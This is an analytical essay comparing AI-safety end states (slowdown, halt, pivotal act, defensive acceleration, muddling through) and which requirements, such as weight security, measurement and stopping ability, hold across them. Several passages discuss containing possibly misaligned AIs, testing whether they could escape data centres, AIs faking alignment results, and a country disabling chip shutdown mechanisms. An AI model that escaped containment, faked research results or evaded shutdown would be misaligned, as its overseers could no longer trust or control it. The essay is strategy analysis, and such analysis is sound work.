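Supporters of a coordinated slowdown want several companies and countries to reach similar levels of AI capability, "rather than letting one project build an overwhelming lead", as 80,000 Hours puts it. They also need the United States and China to sign a deal. If Kokotajlo is right that the country that is behind has more reason to want one, a larger American lead makes China more willing to sign and the United States less willing.

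Suppose that if the United States has no lead, it has a 60% chance of signing an agreement and China has a 20% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that both sign is 12%. With a US lead of several months, each might have a 40% chance of signing, which raises the chance of an agreement to 16%. With a lead of two years, the chances might be 15% for the United States and 60% for China, which lowers the chance of an agreement to 9%. Nobody knows the right figures, and real governments watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. But the example shows how Anthropic could be right that a lead makes China willing to negotiate, while a still larger lead makes an agreement less likely because the United States no longer wants one.

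The kind of lead the United States has also matters. Under Plan A, it would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing them and keep its lead in chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The gap in chips is therefore much wider than the gap between the two countries' best models. A policy that widens only the chip gap can fit a slowdown better than one that keeps every discovery secret, provided that China will still sign. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States would give up its technological lead, and MIRI counts this as a cost.

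If security were so weak that Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods, American companies could slow down early and keep almost all of their lead, because their rivals would slow down too. The *Distillation* describes this case, in which American companies might match the pace that China would reach without their help.

A successful but careful AI company can also help with one end state and hinder another. It is one of Karnofsky's four plays for muddling through, but he acknowledges in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* that the idea is highly controversial and that many of his readers assume such companies do more harm than good. For supporters of a halt, even a careful company at the frontier hastens the arrival of the systems they want to forbid. Its success also gives investors and staff a reason to oppose a treaty.

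MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario is unusual because too much security would undermine it. Rival countries keep AI development slow by threatening to damage one another's projects, so each project must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere with it. MIRI's team rates the risk of war in this scenario as high and isn't sure the scenario would be stable, particularly if developers no longer needed the many thousands of advanced chips that make today's projects easy to see and attack.

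## Which requirements hold under every end state

A larger American lead helps some plans and harms others, so people who can't choose between end states look for work that helps whichever one they end up with. A requirement is robust if it helps under every or nearly every end state and seriously harms none. There are six obvious candidates: security for model weights, measurement of what models can do, technical expertise in government, some trustworthy alignment, the ability to stop a system or a training run, and biological and cyber defence.

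The ratings below are judgements based on the five completed lists. The table has an extra row for keeping algorithms secret, which many people count as part of security.

| | Pivotal act | Defensive acceleration | Coordinated slowdown | Indefinite halt | Muddling through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure weights** | Essential | Essential at first, though some supporters want open weights | Essential | Useful | Essential for dangerous models |
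| **Secret algorithms** | Essential | Mostly unwanted | Unwanted if research is open | Essential for any shortcut to superintelligence | Useful for some methods, but auditors need to see them |
| **Measurement** | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful at first, essential before the halt ends | Essential |
| **Government expertise** | Essential for a national project, unwanted by a secret one | Useful | Essential | Essential | Essential |
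| **Some alignment** | Essential | Essential | Essential | Useful at first, essential before the halt ends | Essential |
| **Ability to stop** | Essential inside the project, unwanted outside it | Useful | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| **Biological and cyber defence** | Useful, except where it protects rivals' chips | Essential | Essential | Useful | Essential |

### Protecting weights and hiding algorithms

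Delaney and colleagues found developer cybersecurity desirable under almost all of their nine visions. But a company can improve security by locking up its weights while still publishing its methods. Under Plan A, companies would do this, which Kokotajlo described in Axios' *First look* (2026) as transparency about "everything but the model weights".

The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* says that model weights must be secure even against foreign governments, because a leak would speed up hidden projects and make misuse easier. It says a leak would not necessarily be fatal, but predicts that this level of protection will become necessary once AIs match top human experts.

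The plan relies on model weights taking up far more space than ideas. Research data centres could send out only about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a ten-megabyte description of a new training method would take ten seconds to send, and a 100-terabyte model would take more than three years. A thief who could hide the theft in only a tenth of the traffic would need about 32 years to steal the model.

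The supplement compares four arrangements, with very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them:

- Total research transparency: the public can see almost all research, and about 67% of progress leaks.
- Filtered transparency: researchers and auditors work inside a guarded boundary and release edited reports, and about 47% leaks.
- Algorithmic security: people inside the boundary may not leave or send messages out, and about 14% leaks.
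- Shutdown: governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, so there is little new to leak.

By these guesses, replacing total transparency with filtered transparency would keep a further 20% of progress from leaking, but the public could no longer examine the evidence for a company's safety claims. The authors prefer total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. They also doubt that anyone can protect algorithms at Security Level 5, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines as security that can withstand the most capable governments. Someone who wants the same slowdown but fears hidden projects more than bad regulation could reasonably choose secrecy.

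A halt has to prevent discoveries as well as leaks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Such research might include methods for training one model across many scattered sites, because those methods would make chip controls harder to enforce.

Some supporters of defensive acceleration may want neither kind of protection. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but still argues for open models because defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Other defensive strategies need controlled weights. IAPS's *Research and News* describes "differential access", managing who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that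 defenders benefit more than attackers.

A narrower requirement, that developers should be able to stop weights from leaving without permission, holds up better. A company that favours open models loses little by having this ability, since it can still release a model when it chooses. The same argument partly supports keeping algorithms secret for now, because a company can publish a method later but can't withdraw one it has already published. Under a slowdown, however, waiting to publish would deprive regulators of outside advice in the risky early years.

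### Measurement and government expertise

A slowdown can cap AI capability only if both governments can tell when a model reaches the cap. Defenders need measurements to know which attacks to prepare for. A project that plans a pivotal act needs to know whether its AI is strong enough to carry out the task and safe enough to try. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American government project continuously assess whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay able to change course if it is not.

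A halt can begin with much poorer measurements of AI ability, because MIRI's draft treaty limits computation rather than ability. Better tests would matter more when governments considered ending the halt.

Even basic measurements can conflict. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend. As of August 2026, independent benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up. Two governments with a shared ceiling would have to agree which result to use.

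"Measurement" also leaves open who sees the results. A secret project needs only its own tests, but auditors and treaty partners need access to the evidence. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes the group's questions to AI companies. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security when the inspector doesn't get the blueprints and has to ask, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

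Testing what a model can do is also different from testing what it tends to do. A test of ability alone could have missed the misbehaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A robust version of this requirement would therefore include both kinds of test and let people outside the company check the results.

Governments need staff who can understand those results, but GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* calls expertise and staffing in government bodies "uncomfortably scarce". *AI Preparedness*, a 2026 report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from the Netherlands. The Dutch government asked its scientific council to study AI and public values. The council took three and a half years to produce a 500-page report that didn't mention large language models, and published it three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

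Governments need expertise under most end states. A slowdown or a halt requires experts to design inspections, and muddling through requires them to write rules and investigate accidents. Under defensive acceleration, governments need enough expertise to choose which defences to fund. The exception is a pivotal act that a company plans in secret, because well-informed officials might stop the project or take it over.

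Officials who understand AI better might negotiate a treaty or decide to race. CFG adds that experts need real authority, and that governments must manage the conflicts of interest of people hired from companies they will regulate. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, and want it to advise senior officials directly.

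### How much alignment is "some"?

Every end state requires some trustworthy alignment, but the word "some" covers very different achievements. The account of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten implies at least four levels of trust:

1. People can get useful work from AIs that may be misaligned, by confining and watching them.
2. People can trust AIs to do alignment research without faking the results.
3. Governments can trust AIs with the final say over the most dangerous decisions.
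4. People have an alignment method that they can show will work for superintelligence.

A halt can begin with AIs that people can contain but don't fully trust. Plan A starts there too, but must reach the fourth level before it ends. A pivotal act needs an AI that people can trust with enormous power, and the project may have only months to build it. Defensive acceleration and muddling through need trust to increase as models become more capable.

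Research on containing AIs is therefore useful under more end states than a general call for "alignment" suggests. Under Plan A, researchers would deliberately create some misaligned AIs in extremely controlled conditions to test whether AIs of that ability could escape from the data centres. The results would help anyone who uses powerful AI. But containment would help much less with a pivotal act, because an AI can't transform the world while it is contained.

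Some supporters of a halt might object to alignment research because it can make AI more useful and profitable. A company that can get its models to follow instructions reliably has a better product and more reason to build the next one. This objection is weaker against methods for detecting deception, because people can also use them to tell when to stop.

### Stopping one system or stopping everybody

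The ability to stop an AI is required under almost every end state, if it means a developer can switch off its own systems and interrupt its own training runs. A company can't safely repair a model it can't stop, and a project attempting a pivotal act needs a way to cancel the task. Developers give up this ability when they release open weights.

The requirement that governments be able to stop every dangerous project in the world has much narrower support. A slowdown and a halt both need this power. A project that plans to act alone would prefer that nobody else had it, and supporters of defensive acceleration have reason to fear how a central authority might use it. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Launch* accepts criticism of safety proposals that rely on "brittle, top-down control", such as a licence for every model above a threshold of training compute.

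Fist and colleagues suggest a version between these two. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues interpret pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new uses for AI, or making further automation safer.

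Supporters of several end states could accept thresholds for government action, because these prepare governments to act without committing them to stop all progress. Thresholds would not satisfy people who think AI training is already too dangerous. Governments would also have to agree on the thresholds before a company has a strong reason to dispute them.

Under Plan A, the ability to stop AI is also temporary. Before the handover to aligned AIs, people need to be able to stop an AI that turns out to be misaligned. After it, a person who could easily override the aligned AIs would bring back the danger the handover was supposed to remove.

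### Why biological defence is the easiest to support

Biological defence, such as cleaner air in schools and more protective equipment in hospitals, makes no end state worse. It is essential to defensive acceleration, and it protects against misuse under a slowdown or a halt. It would be less important after a successful pivotal act, but very useful if the act failed.

*Preparing for Launch* points out that no law of economics or computer science makes defences improve as fast as attacks. Fist and colleagues think cyber defence has an advantage, because developers can use a new model to repair software before attackers get the model. The American government's 30-day early access programme gives defenders some time to do this. Preparing for new biological attacks in the same way looks much harder, so people need to build physical protection before they know which disease they will face.

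Cyber defence helps under most end states, but some plans depend on rivals being vulnerable. A project that aims to burn all the GPUs must get past their defences. Plan B relies on sabotaging Chinese data centres, which better security would make harder. Even Plan A requires each side to remain able to destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses. These conflicts mostly disappear if "cyber defence" means protecting hospitals, power grids and ordinary software, rather than making every AI project impossible to attack.

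CFG supports AI-powered cyber defence but warns that attackers could target the defending AI, especially if its operators configure it badly or can't see how it works. Secure passwords and paper records avoid this problem, though they don't find new flaws in software. A supporter of a halt would prefer defences that existing AI can run, because defences that need ever stronger models create another reason to build those models.

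### Twenty options for five possible futures

CFG has carried out a more structured test of what is robust. It began with more than forty policy options for Europe, taken mainly from its earlier research. Seven members of its staff independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how useful or harmful it would be in each of five scenarios:

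- Plateau: AI progress slows down, while existing models spread.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for military and economic power.
- Diplomacy: an incident or evidence of serious danger leads to international cooperation.
- Takeoff: AI systems fully automate AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

Each evaluator also rated their confidence in every option and chose a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and top-ten votes. CFG marked an option as potentially controversial, but didn't automatically reject it, if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived.

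Four of the twenty options support the candidate requirements discussed here: hiring AI experts into government, using AI for cyber defence, investing in safety research, and building high-security data centres. Another would fund research to protect models against misuse. Measurement appears mainly within larger proposals, such as an international AI research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. No option is devoted to biological defence or stopping a dangerous AI.

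A robust option can be more valuable in some scenarios than in others. CFG considers technical expertise essential in Takeoff and Arms Race but less important in Plateau. It considers safety research valuable in Plateau and critical in Arms Race, where competing companies may neglect it.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five scenarios that Europe may have to face, rather than endings it might try to bring about. It derives them from two uncertain variables, one of which is whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly. The Diplomacy scenario might include a pause in development, but none of the five is an indefinite halt.

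Some options are robust across CFG's scenarios but not across end states. For example, CFG wants special zones where companies can build data centres quickly, because Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. It rates the zones as critical or essential in Arms Race, Takeoff and Big AI, and as at least valuable in its other two scenarios. But they would be harmful under a halt that shrinks the world's chip supply. The results differ partly because CFG was looking for ways to strengthen Europe's position rather than to make AI safe for the whole world.

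The selection also relied on the judgement of seven people from one organisation, and CFG describes the scores as indicative. The report gives two different lists of the six most urgent options. The list in the summary includes hiring experts and protecting models against misuse, but the conclusion replaces these with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors.

CFG also acknowledges that its method ignores how the twenty options affect one another, although it warns governments not to pick and choose among them. For example, the research centre on its list would need computing power from the special zones. If governments adopted the centre without the zones, the centre's original scores would be of little use.

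Fist and colleagues use a different standard for their 23 "low-regret" policies. Among other things, a policy should have some benefit even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than feared, and it should be hard to misuse. This standard protects against misjudging the danger, but not against aiming for the wrong end state. Seven of the 23 policies are meant to extend the American lead in AI, and some of them, such as tighter chip controls, could make a slowdown easier or harder to negotiate.

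### What earlier success stories had in common

*What success looks like* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn, Max Räuker and colleagues, offers another comparison. It sketches six ways in which the arrival of very powerful AI could go well, and lists the factors that would contribute most to each:

1. Alignment proves much easier than expected: fast technical progress.
2. Many technical and political measures work together: benchmarks, warning systems, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, safety norms, bounties for finding faults, security clearances, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.
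3. An accident leads to strict regulation: lobbying, publicity, a larger research field, auditing firms, red teams and benchmarks.
4. The first very powerful AI happens to be aligned: treaties, national laws and steering technology in safer directions.
5. The United States and China lead global cooperation: treaties, diplomacy and control of computing power.
6. A government project wins a large lead: diplomacy, security clearances, red teams and national laws.

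Red teams, which search for ways an AI can fail, are on three of the six lists, and no other factor is on more than two. This supports the case for measurement but suggests that few specific factors are central to every success story. However, the lists include only the factors that stand out, so a factor missing from one may still be useful there. For example, none of the lists includes protecting model weights, although Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend it elsewhere in the same post.

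Some of their stories are also closer to CFG's scenarios than to plans. People can work towards cooperation between the United States and China, but nobody can decide that alignment will be easy. A reader pointed out that easy alignment would still leave open who controlled the aligned AI and what they wanted. One author agreed that the criticism was fair and said that covering every problem would have made the post much longer.

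### Choosing between robust and specific work

Suppose a researcher can work on one of two projects. The robust one is worth 3 under every end state. The other is worth 10 under a coordinated slowdown and 1 under anything else. If the chance of a slowdown is *p*, the expected value of the specific project is

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*.

The specific project is worth more than the robust project's 3 when *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. The Plan A team estimates *p* at 5–20%. The specific project is worth 1.45 at 5% and 2.8 at 20%, so the robust project is worth more throughout that range.

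Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer. If the specific project also helps with a halt, its value depends on the combined chance of a slowdown or a halt. With a 20% chance of a slowdown and a 5% chance of a halt, the project is worth 3.25, more than the robust work. If many people already do the robust work and another researcher would add only 2, the specific project needs a probability of just 1/9. If the specific project instead does harm worth −1 under the other end states, the threshold rises to 4/11, or about 36%. The probability may also depend on the work itself, since governments may be more willing to sign a treaty once somebody has shown them how to enforce it.

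Convergence Analysis argues for robust work because work that supports several success stories tends to leave people with more choices later, even if nobody yet knows what those choices will be. Its examples are raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening organisations that work on AI governance. Raising awareness is less robust than it seems, though, because the people running a secret project would not want it, and Fist and colleagues fear that a public backlash could produce poorly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centres.

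The main argument against robust work is that it may leave every success story incomplete. Suppose a slowdown needs secure weights, good measurement, government expertise and verification. If each of the first three has an independent 90% chance of being ready, and verification has a 10% chance, the chance that all four are ready is about 7%. Raising the three robust items to 99% would increase this to only about 10%, while raising verification alone to 50% would increase it to about 36%.

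Convergence Analysis suggests that if few or no interventions are robust, people might do better to "go all in" on one success story or a small group of compatible ones. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* makes the related point that most strategies will probably work only in some scenarios, so people have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

Some of the work among the six candidates is robust, especially biological defence, measurement and the ability to protect weights. But not everyone has to do it. An engineer who knows how to monitor chips may do far more for a slowdown or a halt than for public health, and others can work on air filters. Convergence Analysis also allows for a conditional strategy, in which people pursue one end state if certain facts hold and another if they don't.

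That strategy works only if the specific requirements are ready in time. Even a crash programme to monitor data centres would take months, so governments have to start before they agree on a slowdown. Fist and colleagues recommend building test sites and one fully verifiable data centre now. Building these would not commit any government to a treaty, but without them a treaty might not be possible when leaders wanted one.

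## How disputes about priorities reflect different success stories

People in AI safety do different work partly because they have different skills, but they also argue about what everyone should do first. Each side sometimes thinks the other is ignoring something obvious. Only some of these arguments would end if both sides aimed for the same end state.

### Four ways to disagree

Suppose two people are deciding whether to fund research on monitoring AI chips. They might disagree about:

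- Which end state is good. One of them may not want superintelligence at all, even if it is aligned, and so may not want a treaty that leads to it.
- Which end state is achievable. Both may want a treaty, but one may be sure that China will never sign.
- What the facts are. They may disagree about how hard alignment is, or how soon AI will be able to do AI research.
- Where one more person or dollar adds most. Both may want the treaty and expect it to happen, but one may think that enough engineers already work on monitoring.

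Factual disagreements are the hardest to classify, because beliefs about the facts influence both which success story people choose and what they do within it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible may prefer a halt to a slowdown. If governments choose a slowdown anyway, the same person will want them to raise the limit on AI capability more slowly.

### Giving both sides the same success story

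One way to test whether a dispute about priorities comes from different success stories is to have both sides assume the same story and ask what they would do first. If they still disagree, the dispute has some other cause.

Suppose one person wants to fund human intelligence enhancement and another wants to fund alignment research by AIs. If both assume a 50-year halt, they may both choose enhancement. If both assume a ten-year slowdown, they may both choose research by AIs, because enhanced children would still be at school when the slowdown ended. If they agree once they assume the same success story, their original dispute was about which story to assume. But if one of them still rejects research by AIs under the slowdown, the dispute is at least partly about whether people can trust that research.

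Even when the dispute disappears, the test doesn't explain why the two people chose different stories. It helps to ask what would make each of them switch. Someone who would give up on a halt after learning that alignment is easy holds their position because of a factual belief about how hard alignment is, while someone who would want a halt regardless has a view about which end state is good.

The test also can't be run with every story. For example, someone who believes superintelligence is impossible can't sincerely plan a slowdown on the way to it.

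### How facts can decide the story

In 2024, Martin and colleagues worked out how much the choice of strategy should depend on facts. They compared cooperative development with "strategic advantage", in which the United States and its allies race to build aligned AI first, and a "global moratorium", in which governments slow or stop the most advanced projects everywhere.

The comparison uses two variables. One is the number of years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The other is the difficulty of alignment, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, the training methods of 2024 are good enough. At levels 4–7, researchers need methods that were still experimental then, such as looking inside a model for signs of deception. At levels 8–10, they need fundamentally new methods, or the problem has no solution. The table summarises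 the strategies that Martin and colleagues favour.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (1–3)** | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Moderate (4–7)** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| **Hard (8–10)** | A moratorium | A moratorium, especially in the first ten years | Cooperative development |

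They call competition a "suicide race" if alignment is very hard and time is short, because it then doesn't matter who builds the AI. They also lean towards a moratorium if such AI could arrive as early as 2027, even if alignment is easy, because society would have too little time to prepare for misuse.

These results describe the effect of facts alone. Martin and colleagues assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies, which they admit is unrealistic, and that all three are possible in principle. They also assume that good-faith talks with China could happen and that regulators could require meaningful alignment tests. A reader who opposes a race because it could lead to war should still oppose it, though less strongly if alignment is easy and time is short. Martin and colleagues filled in the table by judgement rather than measurement, so other people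 could accept the same facts and fill it in differently.

Events in 2026 have made the column for more than 20 years (after 2044, counting from 2024) out of date, though the middle column remains possible. AI models can now break into well-defended test networks without help and write proofs that used to take experts years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that AI is passing human ability "in domain after domain". Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades mostly because people adopt AI slowly, while the table covers when AI becomes able to do the work.

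Losing the last column matters because it was the only one in which Martin and colleagues favoured the same strategy at every level of difficulty. With less than 20 years left, two people who want the same future can end up with opposite plans because one thinks alignment is at difficulty level 3 and the other thinks it is at level 9.

### Nate Soares and the authors of Plan A

Soares wants a halt and Plan A proposes a slowdown, but both aim for similar futures. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares calls Plan A the "best concrete vision of a positive future" he has seen. Plan A, in turn, treats a halt as a serious option.

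If both sides had to work on a slowdown, they would agree about counting chips and inspecting data centres. But even if they shared a success story, they would disagree about what to do once AIs became about as good as human experts. Plan A would put millions of these AIs to work on alignment. Soares thinks an honest researcher would probably conclude that people should not build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen.

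Under a halt, most of the disagreement would disappear because there would be no new AIs to trust or distrust. The two sides would still disagree about how long the treaty could last, which is the main reason one of Plan A's authors gives for preferring a slowdown. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AIs can help with alignment and how long a treaty can last, and only a little about which end state is good.

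The choice between a "slowdown" and a "halt" makes less difference to today's work than the names suggest, since both treaties need much the same inspections. The two sides differ more over which treaty campaigners should ask for. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* argues that recent political momentum points much more towards a shutdown than towards Plan A, so supporters of Plan A should use that momentum to push for a shutdown. This dispute is about what is achievable, and the next few years may settle it.

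One participant in the same discussion disagrees more deeply, finding Plan A's handoff to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Better evidence about alignment might reassure this person that the AIs would be safe, but it wouldn't make the handoff welcome. People who feel this way want a different end state from Plan A's, even if they agree with the plan about inspections.

### Timothy Lee and the power of superintelligence

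Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people like him who don't. He said each side finds it hard to believe that the other is serious.

His objection is about how powerful superintelligence would be, while many other critics of Plan A argue that superintelligence won't arrive soon. Someone could expect AI to beat human experts at every intellectual task by 2030 and still think slow experiments, scarce materials and human institutions would limit what it could do. They would worry less about a sudden takeover but might worry just as much about cyberattacks.

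Lee can't take the test if the assumed success story is a slowdown, because he would have to accept the belief he rejects. Both sides could assume muddling through, but they would probably still set different priorities. Plan A would prioritize detecting early signs of an attempted takeover, while someone with Lee's view would spend more on harms that are already visible. The dispute is therefore about facts, and the choice of success story follows from that disagreement.

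Vitalik Buterin says he would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He is confident of neither, which is one reason he works on defensive technologies that would be useful in both cases.

Buterin also suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of events, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown or pause much more seriously if enough of them happen by a certain date. Each side could accept because it expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could make the agreement binding, since people have already passed many supposed warning signs without stopping.

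Choosing the events is also difficult. A warning is useful only if it comes while people can still act, and mass unemployment might not arrive until well after AI has begun to automate AI research. A better list would include earlier signs, such as how much of a company's research its AIs do without help. But sceptics might then refuse the deal, because they could expect AI to do most research without expecting it to become dangerous.

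Ramez Naam, another critic of Plan A, says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid progress, a risk of losing control and AIs with antisocial aims. He thinks diminishing returns make a rapid takeoff through better software alone unlikely. But he also objects that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Someone might accept such restrictions to avoid a 50% chance of catastrophe but not a 5% chance, so a single objection can depend on both facts and values.

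Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on values. He thinks people's reactions depend mainly on whether they are most afraid of AIs, companies or governments gaining too much power. Mowshowitz replies that their reactions should depend mostly on whether superintelligence is coming. Even if he is right about that, Krier may well be right about how people actually react.

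Part of Krier's dispute with Plan A comes from a simpler disagreement about what the plan contains. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denies holding several views that he attributes to it. The group does not expect AI companies to receive all the profits from AI, and it does not think that nationalising them in all but name would be the best response. The two sides need to settle what the plan contains before anyone can work out why they disagree about it.

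### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the legislation that Amodei proposed at the end of November as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and a possible government power to block training or releases.

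Amodei doesn't support a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Sacks thinks the danger is exaggerated, and in September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

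Even if both men accepted muddling through, with private companies building AI under rules that change as problems appear, they would still disagree about whether the danger is large enough to justify new laws and whether the head of a leading AI company should have much influence over those laws. A shared success story would not resolve their dispute, because it is partly about facts and partly about whom to trust.

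Even people who agree that the danger is serious disagree about whom to trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to oppose regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers want more regulation than Sacks does but share some of his suspicion.

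The suspicion fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost money, and a small company would probably have to spend a larger share of its income on them than Anthropic would. A waiting period slows the company with the strongest model more than its competitors, because that company gains the most from using its model in research. It is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden than whether Amodei is sincere, because a rule that helps Anthropic may still make AI safer, and a sincere person can propose a bad rule.

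Sacks has also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. This is true, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own, far less than Amodei wants the law to require. It is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). Amodei's supporters can say that competition keeps Anthropic from waiting longer, and his critics can say that he isn't willing to give up much. A law that applied to every company would help show who is right, because Anthropic could wait longer without falling behind.

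Supporters of a full stop criticise the same proposals for being too weak. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day offer is more like slowing to 85. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, it will need six more generations to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Even 18 months is far short of the ten years in Plan A.

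This argument would mostly disappear if Amodei and Häggström both assumed a halt, because nobody would then be using new models to build better ones. Their success stories differ partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

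### The same work for different end states

People with different success stories often support the same work, so the stories don't determine their priorities. Supporters of a slowdown and of a halt both want chip verification, for example. Naam rejects Plan A but favours outside audits of AI companies, which Amodei also wants. The AI company employees who signed July's letter on pacing didn't have to agree on when governments should use the tools they asked for, or what should happen afterwards.

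People who share a success story can also disagree sharply about priorities. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about publishing research, limiting chips, and whether countries could punish a violation in time. Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a delay of days could be fatal. A country that planned to break the deal could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend its data centres. It might also copy its model weights before anyone destroyed the buildings. Davidson therefore wants AI systems everywhere to refuse to search for weaknesses in the inspection system. Someone with the same end state in mind would give this work a lower priority if they had more confidence that the threat of destruction would deter violations.

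Other disputes within Plan A are about what it leaves out. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a reader pointed out that the AIs in the scenario help people define torture and slavery for a treaty about space, but that the plan hardly explains how the AIs become good enough at philosophy to do so. One author agreed that this could be very difficult and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The reader had found a missing requirement without proposing a different ending.

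The end state someone prefers is also a poor guide to what they should work on. If *V* is the value of reaching an end state and *d* is how much one person's work raises the chance of reaching it, the work is worth *V* × *d*. Suppose a researcher values a successful halt at 100 and a successful slowdown at 80. If a year spent on the halt would raise its chance by one in 100,000, and a year spent on the slowdown would raise its chance by two in 100,000, the year is worth 0.001 if spent on the halt and 0.0016 if spent on the slowdown. The researcher should work on the slowdown despite preferring the halt. Work on a halt could make less difference because governments are unlikely to agree to one, or because plenty of people already work on it.

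Tyler John, another reader of Plan A, says that he still wants "more nimble plans", which would presumably need fewer unlikely things to go right. He is nevertheless helping to build the verification technology that Plan A needs, so people could easily be wrong about which plan he prefers if they judged by his job.

### When the job comes before the story

People may also choose their work first and then adopt a success story that makes it look important. Amodei's story gives a central role to a careful company at the frontier. He argues that such a company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and that this works best if the company is in the lead. This belief is convenient for him as the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that he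 was already worried about whether to work on AI years before he helped found Anthropic. His beliefs may have led him to the job, the job may have strengthened his beliefs, or both.

Other cases suggest that people sometimes change their work to fit their success story. MIRI turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt, and the signatories of the July letter asked for tools that could slow the projects that pay their salaries. The letter is weaker evidence than MIRI's change of direction, because its signatories gave up much less by signing than they would have by leaving their jobs.

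The same bias could affect people's factual beliefs. Mowshowitz suspects that some people who mainly fear governments choose not to believe in superintelligence because believing in it would make government control harder to oppose. He offers no evidence for this, and the suspicion applies equally to people who do expect superintelligence, since someone who has spent ten years preparing for it has a reason to keep expecting it.

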